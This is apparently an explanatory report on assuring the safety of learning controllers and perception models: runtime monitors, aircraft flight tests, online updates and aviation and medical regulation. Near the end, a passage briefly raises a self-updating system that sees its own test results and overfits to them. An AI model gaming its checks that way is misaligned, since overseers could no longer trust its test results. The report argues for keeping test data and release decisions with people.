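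Engineers can build some of this uncertainty into the proof. Hobbs and colleagues describe a robust barrier condition that must hold for every disturbance in a declared set, but a disturbance outside the set voids the guarantee. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), once measurement error passes a threshold, the proof guarantees only that the system stays within a larger set of states than the engineers intended. Tuning the filter for more protection can also make its commands fluctuate sharply.

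A filter that is itself learned can lose its guarantee. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a learned approximation that runs faster than the exact filter, but the guarantees apply only to the exact filter. *FAITH* (2026) demonstrates a learned filter on a humanoid robot with 29 joints but provides neither a formal guarantee nor safety statistics from the real robot.

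### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter based on barrier functions on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The filter blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

The fallback is a level turn through 180 degrees. The weight λ is near 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. The filter finds this edge by simulating the turn, so it does not need an explicit formula for the whole set.

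Over five flights in September 2024, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The aircraft stayed between the floor of 18,700 feet and the ceiling of 22,700 feet, and within its permitted airspace. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points.

The aircraft exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g. The filter kept its own commands within the limits, but the real control system overshot because it was more complicated than the model. Under a strict reading of the requirement, even such small overshoots would be failures. The aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude limits as control shifted between pilot and filter. The team could have reduced this by giving the pilot less authority. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) notes that most research on barrier functions measures whether safety holds under uncertainty,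 but not how much the filter reduces stability.

Even with 14 clean successes, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 19%, assuming the tests were a random sample of use. The filter also supervised a human rather than a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier used a related filter to supervise a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the same aircraft.

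### Where the burden of proof goes

Runtime assurance is attractive because the safety proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. But engineers need more evidence that the rest of the system works. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that a Simplex system is safe only if the fallback controller and the switching logic run correctly, since the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

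The makers of the invented vehicle would need braking measurements on the worst floor with the heaviest load, the longest possible delay rather than the average, and error limits for the distance sensor. They would also have to show that the switch works when the main computer is overloaded or has crashed. Hobbs and colleagues call this the problem of "who checks the checker" and report that supporters of Simplex answer it by keeping the switch and the fallback simple enough to verify.

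*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't require the fallback to be proven safe in advance. In such designs, the fallback produces a complete recovery plan, and the monitor stores the plan if it passes a check. If a later plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed. Safety then depends on the program that checks the plans, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. In the paper's case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands.

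The makers still need some evidence about the learned controller, because the fallback can fail each time it takes over. If the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses, a policy that triggers it once a day leads to a failure about every 27 years, while one that triggers it 100 times a day leads to a failure about every 100 days. The makers therefore need an upper bound on how often the policy triggers a takeover, which they can estimate by counting takeovers in trials.

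Early flight tests may add a safety pilot as a further safeguard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of having a neural controller fly one aircraft in formation with another. Runtime assurance prevents collisions, and the pilot watches throughout, ready to take control. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts add cost and can themselves fail.

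### Failures with a common cause

Suppose the invented vehicle's policy takes a dangerous action on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the monitor misses a dangerous action on one trip in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of the dangerous actions happen because the camera detector missed a person, and that the monitor uses the same detector to locate people. The monitor misses all of those actions, so the rate rises a hundredfold, to about one trip in 10,000.

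Running a second copy of the detector would not help, since both copies have the same blind spots. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, and applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a simpler perception monitor that can detect only some of the main system's errors. The monitor checks whether positions and speeds are plausible, but needs a separate sensor source to find objects the main system missed or falsely detected.

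A laser scanner would guard against the camera failing to recognise a worker because of their clothes, but it might not guard against every fault that affects both sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a calibration fault can put objects in the wrong place while each sensor appears to be working, and that software can freeze or delay data before the system combines them. If the vehicle is moving at 2 metres a second, a half-second freeze can put distances out by a metre.

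Developers should test the policy and the monitor together on the same scenes and count the cases where both fail, because this can reveal a common cause of failure that nobody thought of.

### Needless takeovers and missing fallbacks

Auto GCAS's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot in a study thought that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out when an intervention feels necessary, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery at the limit of their comfort. The designers then required the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery that would clear the ground.

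A late takeover annoys people less but leaves less room for error. The warehouse vehicle's makers face the same choice. If they design the monitor to allow for any nearby worker stepping into the vehicle's path, the vehicle will stop constantly in busy aisles, perhaps with a forklift close behind. If they design it to treat workers as stationary, the vehicle may stop too late.

Some tasks have no safe fallback. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, although it can circle. A policy that doses sepsis patients can't safely fall back on giving nothing, because withholding treatment from a patient with low blood pressure is one of the unsafe choices that Festor and colleagues counted. A camera detector also has no simple substitute, because if the monitor could reliably detect a person in the image, the vehicle could use it as the detector.

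### Does detecting unfamiliar inputs make a policy safer?

A monitor can watch for unfamiliar situations instead of checking distances, and trigger the fallback controller when an anomaly score passes its threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* points out that for a reinforcement-learning policy, unfamiliarity concerns how the system interacts with its surroundings, so a single input may not reveal it.

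In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that moves a box to a target. The frozen policy succeeded in 99 of 100 runs under its training conditions. The team then changed the task in five ways and counted dangerous drops, in which the box fell to the floor or more than 10 centimetres onto the table. They compared three detectors, each with a threshold that would flag 1% of normal steps. The table shows results for the best one, which compares each new state with a prediction. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published rates.

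| Change to the task | Dangerous drops in 100 runs | Preventable by freezing the arm | Detected in time | Alarms in runs without a dangerous drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 29 | 63 of 64 |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9 | 46 of 88 |
| Box that moves | 68 | 27 | 20 | 32 of 32 |

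All three detectors did well on the usual measure. On average, a step from a changed task had about a 90% chance of scoring as more unusual than a normal step. But the detectors caught an average of only 52% to 65% of dangerous drops in time, and raised alarms in 81% to 85% of runs that needed no intervention. In those runs the task had changed, but the policy could cope with the change.

The low detection rates have two causes. For the heavy box, freezing the arm would always have worked, but the detector often responded too late, probably because the box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it. For the moving box, freezing could not have prevented 41 of the 68 drops, even with a perfect detector.

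If freezing the arm at the first alarm is harmless, the best detector would have cut the runs with a dangerous drop from 198 to 76 out of 500 changed runs. It would also have stopped 227 of the 302 runs that had no dangerous drop. Detection would have made this policy safer, though a factory might not accept so many needless stops. Stopping a robot arm wastes time, but a needless takeover in an aircraft or a moving vehicle can itself be a hazard.

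Later work gives little reason to expect one detector to suit every task. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Different detectors did best on different anomalies, and the best one at detecting changes in the lander's dynamics was slow to respond. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new signal and found no added advantage. The improvement had appeared more than ten times larger in an easier pilot test than in the main evaluation. A safety team should be wary of detector scores from easy tests alone.

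### Which kinds of learning benefit most

Runtime assurance helps most with policies that control a machine, whatever signal they were trained on. A policy from reinforcement learning is hard to judge one action at a time, but a monitor only has to check whether the next state is recoverable. Policies learned from past records benefit in the same way, and a shield can also block actions that the records don't cover if a safe alternative exists. Supervised controllers benefit too. Jäger and colleagues found that Simplex kept a mobile robot safe both when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned by copying recorded behaviour.

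Supervised and semi-supervised detectors gain less from runtime monitors, because a monitor can't correct a detector's failure to detect a person without another source of information about where people are. The main evidence for their safety still comes from labelled tests and a second kind of sensor. An unsupervised anomaly detector is more useful as one of several monitors than as the only trigger for the fallback.

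A runtime monitor can help most with a policy that keeps learning in use, because the recoverable set depends on the vehicle and its fallback, not on the policy's parameters. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain a neural controller during operation after the fallback takes over, then return control to it. They tested the method on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. The monitor can keep such a controller within fixed safety limits, but it doesn't ensure that retraining improves the controller, so updates need their own limits and tests.

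## Online learning and systems that change while in use

If the hypothetical vehicle's navigation policy keeps learning in service, the first update replaces the parameters its makers tested. How much of their safety evidence still applies depends on what an update can change.

### Four kinds of change

The smallest change is to adjust a few numbers within fixed limits. For example, the vehicle could estimate its braking strength after every stop and keep the estimate between 80% and 120% of the factory value. Before delivery, engineers can test both ends of that range, the middle, and sudden jumps in the estimate. Testing quickly gets harder with more parameters, since 23 parameters with three settings each have 3²³, or about 94 billion, combinations.

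A perception model can adapt to new conditions without labels, for instance by recalculating the averages that its network uses to scale each image. Continual training repeats ordinary training on new data, which may alter every weight. Reinforcement learning in service also changes how the data are generated, because the policy has to try actions whose results nobody knows. This exposes people nearby to those actions before anyone has tested what the policy has learned.

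| Kind of change | What changes, and how fast | Evidence that stops applying | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few bounded parameters | A handful of estimates or gains, up to many times a second | Tests at one fixed setting | Tests and proofs that covered the whole range |
| Adapting a perception model | Scaling factors or a few layers, over minutes or hours | Detection rates for each condition; alarm thresholds set on the old outputs | Requirements, and the test images for conditions that still occur |
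| Continual training on new data | Possibly all the weights, every night or week | All test scores and robustness proofs; counts of how often model and monitor fail together | Hazard analysis, requirements, checks on the old labels |
| Reinforcement learning that explores | The policy and the data it collects, on every trip | Failure rates per trip; the rate of fallback takeovers | Braking measurements and the set of recoverable states |

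### How learning in service goes wrong

Drift is the main reason to want a system to keep learning. The inputs may change, as when workers put on winter coats, or the relation between inputs and correct outputs may change, as when a worn floor lengthens the stop after the same brake command. Drift harms frozen models too, and it is slow to show up in test results. If the detector's miss rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, a sample of 600 labelled encounters would have a 95% chance of containing at least one miss. But that chance would be 45% even if the rate had stayed at 0.1%, so the team would need a larger sample to tell the two rates apart.

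A model can forget earlier training as a side effect of online updates. For example, suppose a toy model with one parameter θ has an error of (θ − 1)² on winter scenes and (θ − 3)² on summer scenes. Training in winter sets θ to 1. Training only on summer scenes then moves θ to 3 and raises the winter error from 0 to 4, because the update includes no winter examples to limit the change. A test using only recent scenes would miss this loss until the next winter.

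In a feedback loop, a model's outputs shape its later training data. If the vehicle's detector misses workers in white overalls, and the nightly training treats every frame without a detection as an empty aisle, each update further trains the detector to treat white overalls as background. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the medical example of GRAIL, a company that was developing a blood test for cancer and checking its results against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. Once such a test is in use, its results are likely to change what doctors and patients do, and so affect the diagnoses used to check it. The delay is also a problem, because a company that updated the test weekly would release about 130 versions before it could fully check the first.

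Corrupted data can lead a frozen model to make a bad decision, but they do more lasting damage to a learning model, which can retain the error in its parameters after the fault has gone. When a wheel skids, for example, its sensor counts less distance than the vehicle covers. A vehicle that learned its stopping distance from that sensor would underestimate it and brake later on every trip. An attacker could also supply false data deliberately.

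Exploration can be unsafe even when it is rare. A policy that makes ten decisions a second and picks a random action 1% of the time takes about 360 random actions an hour.

### The X-15 accident of 1967

In the 1960s, pilots flew an aircraft with self-adjusting controls. It was one of the three American X-15 rocket planes, and its adaptive controller was called the MH-96.

A controller's gain determines how strongly it reacts to an error. Low gain makes an aircraft sluggish and excessive gain makes it oscillate, and the best value changes with speed and air density. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) describes how the MH-96 controller monitored its own output at the frequencies where instability was likely. It lowered the gains when it detected oscillation and raised them otherwise. This kept the gains close to the point of instability throughout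 the flight, and pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains.

On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, set out the sequence:

1. A minute after launch, the motor of an on-board experiment began arcing, which disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes.
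2. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its climb and went into a spin.
3. It came out of the spin after three turns, into an upside-down dive.
4. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed.
5. Seventeen seconds after that, the aircraft began to break up.

Barshi and colleagues blame the arcing, not the adaptive controller, for starting the accident. They think the aircraft could very likely have recovered if ground control had abandoned the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. But they attribute its destruction to the loads that the oscillating control surfaces produced. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the controller off, as he was supposed to do when he changed to manual control, but the evidence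 suggests that he forgot under an extreme workload.

A later review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), calls this the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew in a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate for such controllers, but it shows how an assumption about operating conditions can fail. NASA (2015) reports that the experiment had flown before at lower altitudes without trouble, so the team accepted it for every flight. Each fault also looked harmless within its own subsystem. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, warned that designers relying only on simulation might never have found the oscillation, which an older mathematical technique helped explain.

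### What a stability proof guarantees

Researchers responded to such problems by looking for adaptive controllers that they could prove stable. A simple version uses two quantities. Let e be the gap between the vehicle's actual and intended speed, and q the error in its estimate of some unknown constant, such as the effect of its load. Suppose that

rate of change of e = −ke + qw

where k is a positive number and w is a signal the vehicle can measure. The designers choose this learning rule:

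rate of change of q = −γew

where γ is a positive number that sets how fast the vehicle learns. They then define V = e² + q²/γ, which measures both errors together. Its rate of change is

2e(−ke + qw) + (2q/γ)(−γew) = −2ke²

The terms containing q cancel, and what remains is never positive. V therefore can't grow, and neither error can exceed a limit set by the starting values. This argument, called a Lyapunov proof, doesn't show that the estimate becomes correct, because learning stops when e reaches zero, even if q has not.

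The proof assumes that the first equation has the right form, that the unknown quantity stays constant and that the measurements are accurate. If a constant disturbance d adds to the rate of change of e, then V changes at the rate −2ke² + 2ed, which is positive whenever e lies between 0 and d/k. A small, lasting error can then keep pushing the estimate further off. Engineers guard against this with hard limits on the parameters or a dead zone, which switches learning off while the error is small.

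Dydek and colleagues designed a modern controller of this type for a simulated X-15. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control, while the new controller completed the flight. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers.

That claim goes well beyond the evidence. The proof requires known limits on the control surfaces and on the size of the adaptive parameters, and it assumes the aircraft stays near its planned path, which a spinning aircraft doesn't do. The simulation leaves out the dynamics of the motion sensors, and the real disturbance also left the pilot without reliable instruments. Adams recovered from his spin, but the simulated aircraft never did. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that the new design copes better with a sudden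 loss of control power.

### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA tested neural networks that learned in flight on a modified F-15 in early 2006. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes three small networks with 23 weights in total, which the system could update 80 times a second. The networks were meant to restore normal handling after damage. To simulate damage, software froze the left stabilator, a tail surface that helps control pitch and roll.

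Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. These are their ratings for holding position precisely:

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
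| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in both |

The networks' learning brought no consistent improvement. In one of Pilot A's tests, it cut the unwanted roll that came with pitch commands by about 30%, but in two of Pilot B's tests it made the aircraft tend to oscillate in roll. The largest improvement in the table, a change in rating from 5 to 3, came from practice, when Pilot A flew the same failure again without the networks. With two pilots and few ratings, the effect of the networks' learning is hard to separate from the pilots' adaptation.

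Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a weight in the pitch network. A larger weight in the roll network would have cancelled the effect, but the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, so that weight didn't change. The engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, to stop the networks from learning from small errors.

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) states that a Lyapunov proof guarantees limits on the F-15 controller's tracking error and weights. The oscillation is consistent with that guarantee, because an oscillation can stay within those limits and still be unpleasant or dangerous to fly.

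The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, so the team worried most about a fault that would suddenly command a large, sustained movement of a control surface. The first monitor turned the networks off when the aircraft exceeded a limit. In a simulated fault it did so at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. The team therefore added a "floating limiter", which allowed fast commands as long as they didn't persist in one direction. If they did, it capped them, stopped the networks from learning and, after a quarter of a second at most, returned control to the conventional system. This reduced the simulated peak to about 2.3 g. In a few simulated cases the limiter also switched the networks off needlessly, either moments after they started or during a manoeuvre.

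NASA chose a simpler design for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed controller provides most of the control, and an adaptive part increases that controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 an F/A-18 flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories to test the design. According to NASA, it is predictable and directly tied to classical measures of stability. Engineers can therefore produce much of the safety evidence with methods they already know, which would be harder with 23 interacting weights.

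### Limits on exploration and on updates

A policy that explores can restrict itself to actions that earlier measurements support. Say the invented vehicle must keep at least half a metre from a rack while turning a corner. At 1 metre a second, measurements show with high confidence that the clearance is at least 0.9 metres. If the engineers can justify assuming that each extra metre a second costs no more than 2 metres of clearance, then at speed v the clearance is at least

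0.9 − 2(v − 1)

This stays above half a metre at speeds up to 1.2 metres a second, so the vehicle may try that speed. If the measurements at that speed give a lower bound of 0.8 metres, the speed limit rises to 1.35 metres a second. The vehicle learns to corner faster without trying a speed that the calculation rules out.

Safety depends on the figure of 2 metres being correct. If the true clearance is 1 metre at the first speed and falls by 5 metres for each extra metre per second, the vehicle touches the rack in the first experiment. The floor must also stay as it was during the measurements, and the lower bounds must hold for all the trials together, not just for each one separately.

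Limiting parameter changes reduces forgetting. In the winter and summer example, the engineers could add a penalty λ(θ − 1)² for moving away from the winter setting. With λ = 1, training stops at θ = 2, where both errors are 1. A larger λ protects winter performance but makes summer performance worse. Mixing old examples into each update has a similar effect and doesn't require anyone to guess which parameters matter. Neither method guarantees safe behaviour, since a small change in a weight can change a borderline classification from "person" to "pallet". On the F-15, the weight that caused the oscillation was 0.33, well within its permitted range.

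A team can also let a shadow copy learn. The copy receives the same inputs as the active model and updates itself, but its outputs go only to a log. This method suits a detector, because the camera records much the same scene whichever model is active, and people can label the frames on which the two disagree. It suits a policy less well, because the log, like the records in offline reinforcement learning, contains outcomes only for the actions that the vehicle took. A shadow copy can also learn from data that is corrupted or shaped by the active model's mistakes.

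Rollback restores the last approved version. The team has to keep that version's alarm thresholds and supporting software as well as its weights. It also has to remove the data behind the bad update, or the next round of training may repeat the mistake. Rollback works only if someone notices the harm in time and the old version is still suitable. If the makers updated the detector because it made errors around a new fleet of forklifts, restoring the old version brings those errors back, and the vehicle may have to slow down until they have a better version.

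### Fifty-two updates a year

However an update is made, it should pass a release test before it controls the real system. Suppose the test wrongly passes a harmful update 5% of the time, a common standard for a single test. If the makers release weekly, every update for a year is harmful and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

On average, 2.6 harmful updates would get through. Most teams do better than that, but even with five harmful updates in the year, the chance that at least one gets through is 23%.

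The remedy is to set a limit on the chance of error for the whole series and divide it among the updates. If the limit is 5% over the year, each of 52 updates can have a 5%/52 chance, or about 0.1%. This works even if the results are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

| How the team shares the budget | Chance of error allowed per update | Drawback |
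|---|---|---|
| 5%, in equal parts over 52 updates | 0.096% | The team must fix the number of updates in advance |
| 5%, spending half of what remains each time | 2.5%, then 1.25%, and 0.005% by the tenth | Later updates can hardly ever pass |
| 20% over any 15 updates, in equal parts | 1.3% | Errors keep accumulating from one window to the next |

A stricter test needs more data, but the amount grows less than proportionally. To support a claim that its miss rate is below 0.1%, the detector must process about 3,000 independent images without a miss at the 5% level, and about 6,900 at the 0.096% level. Using fresh images for every update at the stricter level would take about 361,000 a year. Good updates would also fail the stricter test more often. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.02%, five times better than required, would pass the smaller test 55% of the time and the larger one only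 25%. A monthly schedule would let the team use more of its data and error budget on each decision.

The team must also decide what to compare each update with. Feng and colleagues studied "bio-creep", in which a series of acceptable-looking changes gradually makes a product worse. In one simulation, an update could lose up to 5 percentage points in sensitivity or specificity (the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right) and still pass the test if the other improved. Each new model lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell switched with each update. Every two approvals therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Performance consistently declined under a policy that compared each model only with its predecessor.

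Comparing each new model only with the original isn't enough either. In a second simulation, the models improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. By then the original was such a low standard that this policy performed worst of those compared. Feng and colleagues prevented the decline by requiring each new model to be acceptable compared with every previously approved model, with an error budget for a moving window of updates (last row of the table).

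Their guarantees assume a constant population. They note that even defining an error becomes difficult when changing conditions keep altering the ranking of the models. Drift therefore weakens the release test while also making updates necessary.

### Why one test set wears out

Collecting new test data for every update is expensive, so teams are tempted to reuse the old set. Developers then learn something about those particular cases from each result, even if they see only "pass" or "fail".

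Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploited this by trying 50 changes on the same 100 cases, keeping those that passed and pushing further in the same direction. The first model was already the best possible, so every change was harmful. With an uncorrected test at the 10% level, at least one harmful change passed in 75% of the runs. They measured performance as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the tests indicated that this chance had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

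The correction has to cover every test the developer might have run. What the developer tries next depends on earlier results, so 15 updates with pass-or-fail answers make a tree of 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible tests. Dividing a 10% allowed error rate equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, which makes the tests so strict that they block many good updates.

Feng and colleagues recover some of that loss in two ways. When an update passes, they give its share of the budget to later tests. They also take into account that successive models resemble one another, especially if the developer has written an update plan in advance. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly beneficial updates, the equal division approved an average of two updates out of 15, and their best method approved 5.5. The ranking measure ended at 0.75 with the equal division and 0.80 with their best method,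 which also came first in a test on hospital records with 500 admissions.

These methods protect against overfitting to the test set, but not against drift. Results from a test set collected last year can be statistically sound for the warehouse as it was then, but may not apply to it now. The hypothetical vehicle's makers could keep a reserved set of old conditions to detect forgetting, add newly labelled scenes for each release, and tell the developers only whether the update passed.

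### Bragg and Habli's argument for a system that keeps learning

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed a safety argument for a system that goes on learning in service. It rests on four claims:

1. The system's current configuration is safe.
2. When learning changes its behaviour, the change introduces no new hazardous behaviour.
3. If a safe change isn't possible, the system can move safely to a fail-safe state.
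4. That state is safe.

Safety engineers traditionally predict what could go wrong before deployment and add constraints to prevent it. Bragg and Habli argue that nobody can predict every future state of a system that learns, so assurance has to continue in operation. The system would need "leading indicators", warning signs that it is approaching an unsafe state. They also suggest that too many constraints could make a system less safe by preventing it from learning what safe behaviour is. They treat the evidence for their claims as outside the paper's scope.

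The F-15 flights support part of this, because the dead zone was a constraint that prevented useful learning, and no simulation before the flights had led the engineers to change it. The four claims also separate what the team had established from what it hadn't. The floating limiter was good evidence for a safe return to conventional control, but the roll oscillation showed that the second claim was false for some changes. On the X-15, the third claim depended on an overloaded pilot remembering to switch the controller off.

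The argument does not rule out bio-creep. Its second claim covers each change separately, so a detector could become slightly worse at a known task with every update without ever introducing a new hazard. The argument also needs a claim that the whole series of changes keeps risk within the original limit. Leading indicators can fail too. During the F-15's oscillation, the roll errors were below the threshold for learning, so a monitor with the same threshold would not have raised an alarm.

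The case against constraints is weaker when a mistake would harm other people. Bragg and Habli compare a learning system to a child who learns through pain not to touch hot surfaces. But a vehicle that learned about collisions this way would injure someone else, such as a worker. They accept this difficulty and suggest that the system learn such lessons in simulation, although they note that a simulated environment can differ from the real one.

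Later work has supplied only some of the missing evidence. Imrie and colleagues showed what each stage of an argument for reinforcement learning could contain, but the vehicle in their study had finished learning before verification began. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues still describe safety cases for reinforcement-learning components as challenging to construct.

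Bragg and Habli also ask how far a system should be allowed to write its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call "highly contentious". One reason not to allow it is that a system that could see its own test results and adjust itself could overfit to them, much faster than the simulated developer who tuned a model against 100 test cases. The test data and the decision to release an update should therefore stay with people, or at least with separate software that the learning component can't influence.

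## What regulators accept and how approved models may be changed

Europe's aviation regulator wants to bar certified systems from learning in operation, so that people decide what is released. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer describe future changes to a model in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make those changes later without applying again. Other sectors fall between these two approaches, and several of the rules are still drafts.

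### Aviation

No binding European rule yet deals specifically with machine learning in aircraft. The closest is EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), which turns the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people (Level 1) or team with them (Level 2). EASA plans to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. Because EASA treats semi-supervised learning as a mixture of supervised and unsupervised learning, a detector trained partly on pseudo-labels is presumably covered too.

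The proposal rules out learning in use, at least for now, as EASA confirms in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers may retrain a model offline and install the new version through a controlled, documented change. Monitoring in service should show when a change is needed. For now, EASA also limits how critical an AI system's function may be.

Retraining requires operational data, which may be hard to get. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in the same article that manufacturers should use pilots' data only with the pilots' collective consent and only within the scope of the originally certified system. A manufacturer might therefore have to negotiate for the new flight data it needs to correct a model.

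The public comment period on the NPA closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to each area of aviation. Until the rules are final, developers must agree with the regulator on the evidence for each project, as Collins Aerospace did with the FAA for its altitude adviser.

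EASA's concept paper has a wider scope but isn't binding. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge) and Level 3 systems, whose human users may be far away or absent. EASA can cover reinforcement learning without allowing a policy to learn in flight, because developers can train the policy in a simulator and then freeze it.

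mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes two ideas that could affect how quickly such systems enter service. One is "shadow operations", in which a system runs in order to gather real-world data. For a policy, these records would again lack outcomes for actions that nobody took. The other is a "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. A developer would need better evidence for such a benefit than the AI Clinician's projected halving of sepsis deaths, which came entirely from past records.

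The joint SAE International and EUROCAE standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is narrower than either EASA text. The August 2025 draft limits the first issue to supervised models that do not adapt in use, up to design assurance level C. Level C applies when a failure would have major effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload. Developers can't use the standard if the hazard analysis calls for a higher level. The drafting committee says it excluded online learning to limit risk. It regards a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, so it has no category for a model that changes after qualification.

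The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but the first ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists a gap analysis on reinforcement learning for 30 June 2027. That report will identify what the standard lacks, so requirements for reinforcement learning will probably come later still. The delay matters because, as *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) notes, regulators are expected to recognise the standard as a means of complying with EASA's coming rules.

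If the invented vehicle were an aircraft, all of these texts would cover the first version of its camera detector, which was trained only on human labels. EASA's proposal would also cover the anomaly detector, but the first issue of ED-324 would not. Only the concept paper would cover the navigation policy, and none of the texts would give the vehicle's makers an approved way to let that policy learn in service.

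### Predetermined change control plans in medicine

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device in the United States normally has to make a new marketing submission. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes the manufacturer can specify in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a plan can accompany any of the three main kinds of application: premarket approval for the riskiest devices, 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on the market, and the De Novo route for new types of device with lower risk.

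The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). An earlier final version widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general, so the FDA doesn't restrict these plans to one kind of learning. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, considered the wider scope the most noteworthy difference from the draft.

*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the three parts of a plan. The table shows what each part might contain if the same scheme applied to the invented vehicle's camera detector.

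| Part | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, whether people or software will make it, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at some sites | Retrain the detector on new workwear up to four times a year, with the same network and camera, for every vehicle |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the model, with pass marks fixed in advance | Use newly labelled images from three warehouses; require 95% detection for every type of clothing and posture; release in one warehouse first |
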